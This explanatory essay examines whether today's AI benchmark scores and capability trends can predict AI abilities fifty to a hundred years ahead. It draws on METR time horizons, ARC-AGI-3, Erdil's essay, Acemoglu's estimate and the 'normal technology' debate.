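# Forecasting what AI will be able to do in 50 to 100 years, and why today's benchmarks may not predict it

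## What does it mean to forecast AI fifty or a hundred years ahead?

Long-range AI forecasting means trying to predict what AI will be able to do several decades from now, when it will gain those abilities, and how people will use them. Many current forecasts cover only the next few years. Fewer extend fifty or a hundred years, to the 2070s or the 2120s, and those that do are often based on what AI systems can do now or how fast their test scores have been rising. Researchers disagree about whether either helps at all in predicting that far ahead.

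### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and now also work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,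 2026). In software, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. By March 2026 its estimate for one new model was about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, according to AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America also reports.

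### Capabilities and the tests that measure them

A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes how well the system does it in its definition. Conditions can greatly affect the result. Earlier language models were poor at adding large numbers until users told them to work step by step, and then their performance jumped. Anyone who had tested them only without that instruction would have concluded that they couldn't add large numbers well. Capabilities are separate from how many people use a system and how it affects wages or warfare.

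A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which take top mathematicians hours or days. The best systems scored under 2 percent when the benchmark came out in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 25 percent the following year.

Benchmark scores are sometimes weak evidence of capability. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI work inside their companies. At an 80 percent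 success rate, the task lengths that Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. Those multiples depend on converting a general index into hours of work, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Naam plausibly attributes the gap to the need for test tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, since real work is messier.

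A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. If two students get full marks on a primary-school arithmetic test, their teacher cannot tell from the scores which of them knows calculus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

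Extrapolation means forecasting by extending a past trend, and forecast distance is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. For example, on 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, a forecast distance of just under one year. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would make 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that. Cotra guessed 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, and put the likely range at roughly 15 to 40.

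By March a newer model had an estimated task length of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the January forecast for December was much too low. But the benchmark was close to saturation and too imprecise to show how far off the forecast was. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would have meant almost no progress since January, and the high end was well above the whole range Cotra had thought likely for December.

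### Three claims that are often run together

Arguments that present AI is a poor guide to distant AI usually contain one or more of the following claims.

- **(a)** What AI cannot do today sets no limit on what it will do later.
- **(b)** Today's scores, and the rate at which they change, do not predict the date or the form of later capabilities.
- **(c)** Future AI will therefore be far more capable than today's.

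Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, defends versions of (a) and (b) for anything beyond a few years.

Claim (a) is modest. It means only that if no system does something today, it doesn't follow that no system ever will. The Riemann hypothesis is a recent reminder of why that inference is unsafe. The claim concerns failures that come from present methods, data or computing power. It doesn't cover tasks that are provably impossible even for future AI, such as writing a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

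Claim (b) is stronger, and how believable it is depends on how far ahead we are forecasting. Over a year or so it looks too strong, at least for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For those tasks, as Erdil grants, extending past data is often the more reliable method. Even there, Cotra came to think that the January forecast was right about the direction of progress but too low on its speed. At fifty years claim (b) is much easier to believe, though it shouldn't be taken for granted.

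Claim (c) does not follow from (a) and (b), even if both are true. Passenger aircraft, for example, got faster quickly from 1930 to 1960. An engineer in 1960 could have said, correctly, that the limits of the existing fleet did not rule out faster airliners, and that the record of the past thirty years was no guide to the next thirty. Speeds then levelled off at about 500 knots. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses this history as its analogue for a future in which AI progress stalls by 2030, one of four scenarios that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Its analogue for slower progress is the discovery of antibiotics, which boomed from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed. For continued progress it uses computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades, and for accelerating progress it uses DNA sequencing, which improved faster than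 exponentially between 2000 and 2020. Someone could have asserted (a) and (b) early in any of these histories, even though the four technologies went on to follow different paths.

A line of probability makes the same point. Let *F* be the event that AI in 2076 is far more capable than today's, and let *E* be today's scores and their growth. If *E* carries no information about *F*, then

P(*F* | *E*) = P(*F*).

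The forecaster disregards the scores and keeps the probability that other evidence had already supplied, whether that was 90 percent or 30. Claim (a) removes a reason to be confident that AI will stay limited, but it gives no reason to be confident that AI will advance.

So (c) needs evidence of its own. Some people cite the steep curve of recent progress. They may be right, but they are using the present rate of change as a guide, which means giving up (b). Others look for evidence that does not depend on trends. They usually cite the human brain as an existence proof, a working example that shows a capability is physically possible. A forecaster cannot dismiss a sceptic's trend line on the ground that trends mean nothing over fifty years, and then rely on a steeper one. Likewise, a sceptic who shows that (c) does not follow from (a) and (b) has not shown that (c) is false.

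### What is possible, when it arrives, and what people do with it

Aircraft also show why forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2076 is different from forecasting how people will use it. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so airliners faster than 500 knots were possible. But airlines gave them up, and passengers in 2026 fly at about the speed their grandparents did. A forecaster in 1960 could have correctly predicted that supersonic airliners would be built and still have been badly wrong about how fast people would fly in 2026.

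Forecasts of what AI could eventually do are based on physical limits and working examples, and don't include a date. Predicting when AI will be able to do something also requires estimating how much money, computing power and talent people will put into the problem, and how hard it will turn out to be. Whether and how society then uses a capability depends on its price, the law, habit and whether anybody wants it.

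Sarma and colleagues divide the later part of this path into three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into products and ordinary work. Finally, it begins to change productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will affect the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

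A technology can exist for decades before it has a large economic effect. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A similar lag would take up 40 to 80 percent of a fifty-year forecast, so an AI capability that first appeared in 2050 might not noticeably affect the economy until sometime between 2070 and 2090. But software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help to speed its own adoption. The electrical lag is therefore better treated as a warning that delays can be long than as an estimate of how long AI's will be.

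### Why fifty years differs from five

Bengio and colleagues limit their scenarios to 2030 and say anything later is even harder to forecast. The computing power that developers use to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000, which Bengio and colleagues consider technically feasible. Fifty years would multiply it by about 10³⁵. Since the largest training runs already exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a single run in the 2070s would need some 10⁶¹. Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as a physical ceiling on all the useful computation in the evolution of life. Growth therefore has to slow within the fifty years, but we can't tell from past data when it will, which supports their caution about forecasting beyond 2030.

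The methods used to build AI also change. From 2012 to 2019, the dominant approach was to train systems on labelled examples to predict the labels. Next came large language models, which learn from unlabelled text. Since about 2025, much of the progress has come from further training after that stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. That makes three broad approaches in under fifteen years. Fifty years leaves room for several more, and a hundred years for approaches with no recognisable connection to today's. The tests will have to change too. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a forum essay, points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores even for the systems of 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

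The largest difference may be who does the research. A November 2026 METR study estimated how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.) The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about how to interpret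 the evidence.

If AI even roughly doubled the pace of research, calendar years would become a poor measure of progress. If the doubled pace then held, the fifty years to 2076 would bring a century of progress at the earlier rate. They would bring far more if the pace kept rising, but perhaps little more than fifty years' worth if slow experiments or scarce chips used up the gain. About a year of data from one company, much of it redacted, is not enough to tell which would happen.

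## Does what AI can do now mislead us about what it will do later?

Erdil argued in a March 2025 essay that what AI can do now misleads us when we forecast more than a few years ahead. Forecasters can extend the record of what AI systems have done and how fast they have improved, or they can estimate how hard a task is in itself from how much computation the human brain spends on it, how much training data exists, and how difficult it is to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Extending the record suits tasks that AI can already do to some degree. If the best system solves 30 percent of a set of programming problems this year and 45 percent next year, researchers have a rate of improvement to work with. If every system scores zero, they have no such rate, and extending the record would predict that scores stay at zero.

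Erdil expects most of the gains from AI to come from tasks it can't yet perform. If so, a forecaster who looks only at present abilities will badly underestimate how fast AI will advance and how large its effects will be. The essay doesn't defend this premise at length, but it's reasonable, because by one estimate the tasks exposed to language models account for about 20 percent of American wages. That estimate doesn't show whether AI will ever do the work behind the other 80 percent. The essay's evidence that it could is the human brain, a physical system that already does that work.

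Some forecasters allow for new abilities, but Erdil thinks they usually allow for too little, because they picture AI spreading gradually to tasks that resemble the ones it already does. Erdil's examples of what this misses are robotics and remote office work, neither of which had a good benchmark in early 2025. If good benchmarks had existed, AI systems would have scored so low that a straight-line projection might have put a perfect score decades or even centuries away. Scores on other benchmarks, however, have rarely risen in straight lines.

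### Four forecasts from earlier kinds of AI

The plainest extrapolation among Erdil's cases comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and assumed that it would carry on at the same pace. That put human-level AI a century or more away. If a field has covered a fraction *p* of the distance in 20 years, the time left at a constant pace is

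20 × (1 − *p*) / *p* years.

An expert who thinks the field has come a tenth of the way in 20 years would forecast another 180 years, and one who thinks it has come a fifth of the way would forecast another 80. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the total distance, which is hard to judge from partway along, and on the pace staying the same. Although nobody can strictly prove a forecast of a century or more wrong before the 2110s, the pace has not been steady since 2012, when the leading systems were learning to label pictures.

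Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a different kind of mistake in 2013, when they estimated how susceptible various jobs were to computerisation. They wrote that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules" for each contingency. Language models do many tasks for which nobody wrote such rules, and nobody fully understands the calculations inside them. Frey and Osborne nevertheless put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation.

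Frey and Osborne were wrong about how AI would work, but their view that computers would do relatively well where success is quantifiable and easy to evaluate has held up better. Erdil grants that clear criteria still matter, but for a new reason. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can train a model by rewarding the correct ones, a method called reinforcement learning. AI's abilities in late 2026 fit this fairly well, since it is very strong at proofs that a computer can check and weaker at work that calls for judgment.

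Later in the 2010s, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI in their book *Prediction Machines* as a technology that makes prediction cheap. That description fit the systems of the time, which predicted labels. Erdil complains that people then assumed future AI would be a better version of the same thing, and so failed to anticipate systems that write and draw. The description still holds in a narrow sense, since a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. But someone who used it in 2018 to guess the products of 2025 would more likely have thought of better credit scoring than of a chatbot that writes software.

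The remaining case is *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), a magazine article for executives. Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, explained that almost all recent progress came from software that turns an input into a simple response, such as a photograph into a label or a recording into a transcript. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after. As Erdil points out, the article’s table of what such systems could do has no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation, question answering or reading comprehension, all of which looked like central abilities of AI by 2025.

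Ng was describing AI "right now", so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. He said that a breakthrough might well make higher levels of intelligence possible, though nobody yet had a clear path to one. The table is better evidence that a reader could have learned little from a careful expert's list of what AI could do then about what it could do nine years later.

Only Hanson extended a measured rate of progress. The other cases rest on an accurate or nearly accurate account of how AI worked at the time. They go wrong if someone assumes AI must work that way, and a better trend line would not have corrected that assumption.

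### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Erdil spends longest on a forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of what AI will add to the economy in ten years. Acemoglu combined estimates of how many tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it saves on each. As the essay reconstructs it, the calculation has four inputs:

- Tasks exposed to language models make up about 20 percent of American wages.
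- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23 percent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, so applying it to language models is already a guess.
- Where firms do automate, they save about 30 percent of labour costs.
- Labour is about half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 15 percent.

The share of tasks that firms automate is then 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent. When the cost of a task falls by 15 percent, the same money buys 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much, a gain of 17.6 percent. Multiplying the two gives

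0.046 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 percent over the whole ten years.

The published paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, puts the gain at no more than 0.66 percent. Most of the difference comes from the last step of the calculation. Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving. He therefore multiplies 4.6 percent by 15 percent instead of 17.6 percent, which gives 0.69 percent, and rounding could explain the rest. Erdil also calls the number a rise in economic output, but Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is a rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's estimate for output itself is 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Neither correction weakens the argument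 much, since all of these figures are small.

The calculation represents AI's capabilities by the share of tasks exposed to it, 20 percent. Researchers estimated that share in 2023 for language models, and the calculation keeps it constant for a decade. Erdil accepts the result as reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but expects AI to gain abilities within ten years that would expose many more tasks.

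But raising that input alone makes less difference than one might expect. The table below shows the results of the reconstructed formula when only the named inputs change.

| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.8% |
| 60% of tasks exposed | 2.4% |
| All tasks exposed | about 4% |
| 80% of tasks exposed, 80% of those worth automating, 80% of labour costs saved | about 43% |

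Even if AI could do every task in the economy, the formula would give a gain of only about 4 percent, because firms would still find automation worth the cost for just 23 percent of tasks and would still save little on each. The formula gives a large gain only if all the inputs rise together. (It is also unreliable for changes that large. Hulten's version gives 26 percent for the last row, whereas the two should nearly agree when changes are small.) Better AI would probably raise the other inputs, since firms would use a cheaper and more reliable system in more places. But those inputs also depend on equipment, regulation and how firms organise work, which a forecast of AI's abilities doesn't settle.

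Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Later gains would have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of whether it was right. Acemoglu also asks which applications will change how people work, and where new tasks for people will come from. "I don't think we know those yet," he told MIT. His arguments cover a single decade, so they are of little use in forecasting AI in 2076.

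### The "normal technology" objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Acemoglu in separating AI's abilities from its effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, so they don't dispute that present failures set no limit on later abilities. But they argue that each step from a new method to its effects on society has its own speed limit, which a more capable model doesn't remove.

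The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests counted cases that doctors had already spotted as successful predictions. Errors like this make hospitals and regulators justifiably slow to trust complex systems.

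Self-driving cars show a similar limit on development. In a few hours of playing against itself, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but a car that practises badly can kill someone, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slow for the same reason wherever AI must learn from experiments on people or institutions, from drug trials to economic policy.

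They also warn against reading too much into tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which suits a language model. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment, and the work is much harder to mark, with no single right answer. If the most important work is also the hardest to test, scores will keep making AI look closer to replacing lawyers than it is.

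The strongest reply came from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly leads to systems far beyond human ability. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the most eager users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. AI companies are the most eager, and few rules stop them from using their own models to do AI research. The group expected this to start a cycle of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. It also argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the twenty years AI has needed reflect how much data current methods require, not a fixed limit. Erdil similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor have projected a weakness of current methods into the future.

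The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cited a medical association's survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors rely on the answers. The newsletter also gives little weight to ChatGPT's first 100 million users, many of whom were just curious. A year later the total had apparently only doubled. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

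Narayanan and Kapoor make one prediction about ability itself, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and skilled teams are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that there must be a limit but sees no reason for it to lie at the current human level. It suggests that the same reasoning in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom selected amateurs and then organised teams later surpassed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes the use of tools, including AI, so better AI can also raise the human performance it is compared with. That is a fair point, but it makes their prediction harder to test.

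Much of this dispute matters less at fifty years than at ten. Even a delay as long as electricity's, Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, would fit inside fifty years. They also decline to say what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today's. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. So they agree with Erdil that the present is a poor guide to the distant future, but unlike Erdil, they don't offer another forecast in its place.

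### Forecasts that expected too much

All of Erdil's cases date from 2012 to 2024, when AI repeatedly gained abilities that few people had expected. In each case, according to the essay, forecasters expected too little. Looking only at forecasts that turned out too low can't show how well the method usually works. A fair test would also include forecasts that turned out too high.

Many predictions about AI have been too optimistic. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes a 1970s prediction by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. No machine of the time could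 do these things, so Minsky can't have been extrapolating from past performance at them. He looked past the limits of existing systems, as Erdil recommends, and was wrong by decades.

Present trends can also mislead people into expecting too much. NASA received 0.1 percent of the US federal budget when it began in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Carlini notes that a sensible person in the 1960s might have expected a base on the Moon and people on Mars. But NASA's share halved within the next five years, and the last crew to walk on the Moon left in 1972.

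Erdil's essay doesn't show that the alternative method has a better record. Its most famous example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 predicted human-level AI for 2029. That date was still four years away when the essay appeared, so the prediction couldn't yet count as a success. Kurzweil also relied on a trend, since he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Erdil extrapolates in a similar way by expecting AI to change as much in the next decade as it did in the last. That may well be right, but it uses the recent rate of surprises to predict the future rate.

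The AI Futures Project compares people who dismiss speculative AI risks to those who played down COVID-19 in early 2020, then asks whether it is unfair to pick COVID-19 over scares that came to nothing, such as the one about Halley's Comet in 1910. It thinks the comparison is fair, because being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. This is sensible advice about precautions, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how often alarming predictions come true.

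Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote, more modestly suggests widening the range of forecasts. Until about 2021 he thought language models were fun toys with no practical use. He was fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Having been so wrong, he no longer trusts claims that language models can't get past some particular point. Physics explains why a tower or a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. He also thinks progress could slow because data or money runs out, or because each new trick is harder to find than the last. He therefore wouldn't be surprised if AI surpassed experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if it merely got cheaper and somewhat better.

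He thought both extremes were less likely than something in between. If a well-informed researcher could not rule out either extreme over five years, present evidence can hardly justify a narrow range of outcomes over fifty years.

### Evidence since March 2025

The plateau that Carlini thought possible after a year or two has not appeared. He had suggested that GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model that scored only slightly better than GPT-4, might be an early sign of one. Twenty-one months later, METR still finds exponential improvement in some capabilities. Carlini had also listed limits that people might think language models could never overcome, and said that models had already partly overcome most of them. He thought one limit might last, which was that these models can't generate new knowledge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, even though a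 mathematician worked with the model to find it.

The proof also supports Erdil on a more specific point. The 2023 study behind Acemoglu's 20 percent treated a need for scientific skills as a reason to expect a task to resist automation by language models. Erdil argued the opposite, reasoning that evolution made people very efficient at seeing and moving but not at doing science, so machines have less catching up to do in science. Mathematics is only one part of science, but there Erdil's expectation has been much more accurate.

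Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about tests has held up well too. The gaps that Epoch AI and Naam found between benchmark scores and real work suggest that tasks that are easy to grade still make AI look more capable than it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about self-improvement look weaker. In September 2025, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if the field got there. Fourteen months later, METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That is closer to what the AI Futures Project expected, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted a gradual increase in automated research and argued that outside bottlenecks would slow AI's effects in any case.

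None of this tests Erdil's central claim very well. AI could already do some mathematics and programming in March 2025, so rapid progress in those fields is on the kind of task for which the essay recommends extrapolation. Work that AI could barely do at all then would be a better test. Epoch AI's own daily tasks are closer to that, and the best models of November 2026 still fell short on them.

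## Why do benchmark scores lose their meaning over decades?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that writes tests of general reasoning, released a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It tests AI systems on small turn-based games they have never seen. They get no instructions, so they have to explore and work out the rules and the goal in order to win. People can solve all the games, but at launch the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3 and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

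On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the near-perfect score to this surrounding software. The software accounts for the 37-point gap between the two setups, but for much less of the rise since March, because the same model scored 62.7 percent without it. Even on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 38.6 to 62.7 percent as testers raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum.

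### What a forecaster could have inferred in March

A forecaster in March knew that people could solve the games and that the leading models were failing almost completely. But the scores gave no rate of improvement to extrapolate and very little idea of how much better a model would have to become to solve the games.

The usual shape of benchmark results explains why. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score on a benchmark as

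score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent, and a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve is almost flat near the bottom, so under this formula, going from 0.1 to 0.9 percent takes as large a gain in capability as going from 25 to 75 percent. A forecaster who sees a score of "under 1 percent" therefore can't tell whether models are about to reach the steep part of the curve or are nowhere near it. This problem remains even if ARC-AGI-3 scores follow the formula only roughly.

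The history of earlier benchmarks was a better guide to progress than the near-zero score. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a forecaster could reasonably have guessed that some model would come close to the maximum by spring 2028. On the adapted setup, a model did so in about six months. The forecaster would have been right to expect improvement but would have dated it much too late, which is still better than concluding from the score that success was decades away.

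### The top of the scale

The S-curve is just as flat at the top. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points and the adapted score by 0.1. Someone who saw only the adapted scores might have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at these games.

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, and AI now moves through such a range in a year or two. Ho and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, although o3 is more capable. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better.

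### Test writers aim just ahead of current models

A test that every system passes can't distinguish between them, so researchers choose tasks that current systems mostly fail. ARC Prize is already on the third version of its benchmark for this reason. In its 2025 contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry scored 24.03 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 percent.

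A low score on a new benchmark partly reflects its writers' decision to choose tasks that current AI does badly. If researchers keep writing such tests for the next thirty years, a forecaster in any of those years will see low scores on the newest tests and nearly perfect scores on older ones, however capable AI has become.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured speed of progress. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks behind its time horizons and re-estimated models it had already tested. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

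### Leaked questions and targeted training

Benchmarks that stay in use for years tend to leak into training data. People post the questions and answers online, developers gather that text to train the next model, and the model can then score well partly from memory. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing over a thousand new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, though the best models of the time showed little sign of this.

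Evaluators now keep many of their tasks private, but developers can still train models on similar ones. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, where a computer can check the answers. The improvement is real, but a forecaster who treats it as the pace of AI in general assumes that progress in other skills has sped up too.

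Evaluators who keep the same questions for decades get a continuous record, but the questions will leak and models will reach the maximum score. If evaluators replace the questions, they have to work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

### Skills that go together in people

An AI that has finished several two-hour jobs is much harder to trust with another than a programmer with the same record. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore an average over tasks that take people a similar amount of time but differ widely in difficulty for the model.

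Time horizons differ even more between fields. METR found exponential trends outside software too, but at different levels, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon is ten hours for one kind of work and six minutes for another, their average doesn't describe either kind well.

Even models with similar overall benchmark scores can differ a lot in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. But Hong reports that when Epoch's staff graded the two models by hand on Epoch's own daily tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

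### After AI passes human performance

Test writers often give a score meaning by comparing it with human results. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which is efficient by human standards. A later model that needed half as many actions would also beat the median human on nearly every level, so the comparison would barely change. Researchers could count actions directly, but that count can't fall below the minimum number of moves a game requires.

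METR's task time horizon seems to escape this problem, since it measures tasks in human working time, which has no maximum. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve for each model:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* increases. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is 50 percent.

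### From 27 hours to 146 million work-years

In March 2025 METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the leading horizon at about 50 minutes, with a doubling time of seven months. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. If that pace held, the horizon after *m* months would be

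27 × 2^(*m*/3.6) hours.

Ten years is 120 months, or about 33 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 10.8 billion, to 292 billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 146 million work-years.

| Date, if the trend held | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours |
| Autumn 2028 | 1 work-year |
| Spring 2030 | 40 work-years, a whole career |
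| November 2036 | about 146 million work-years |
| November 2076 | about 2 × 10⁴⁸ work-years |

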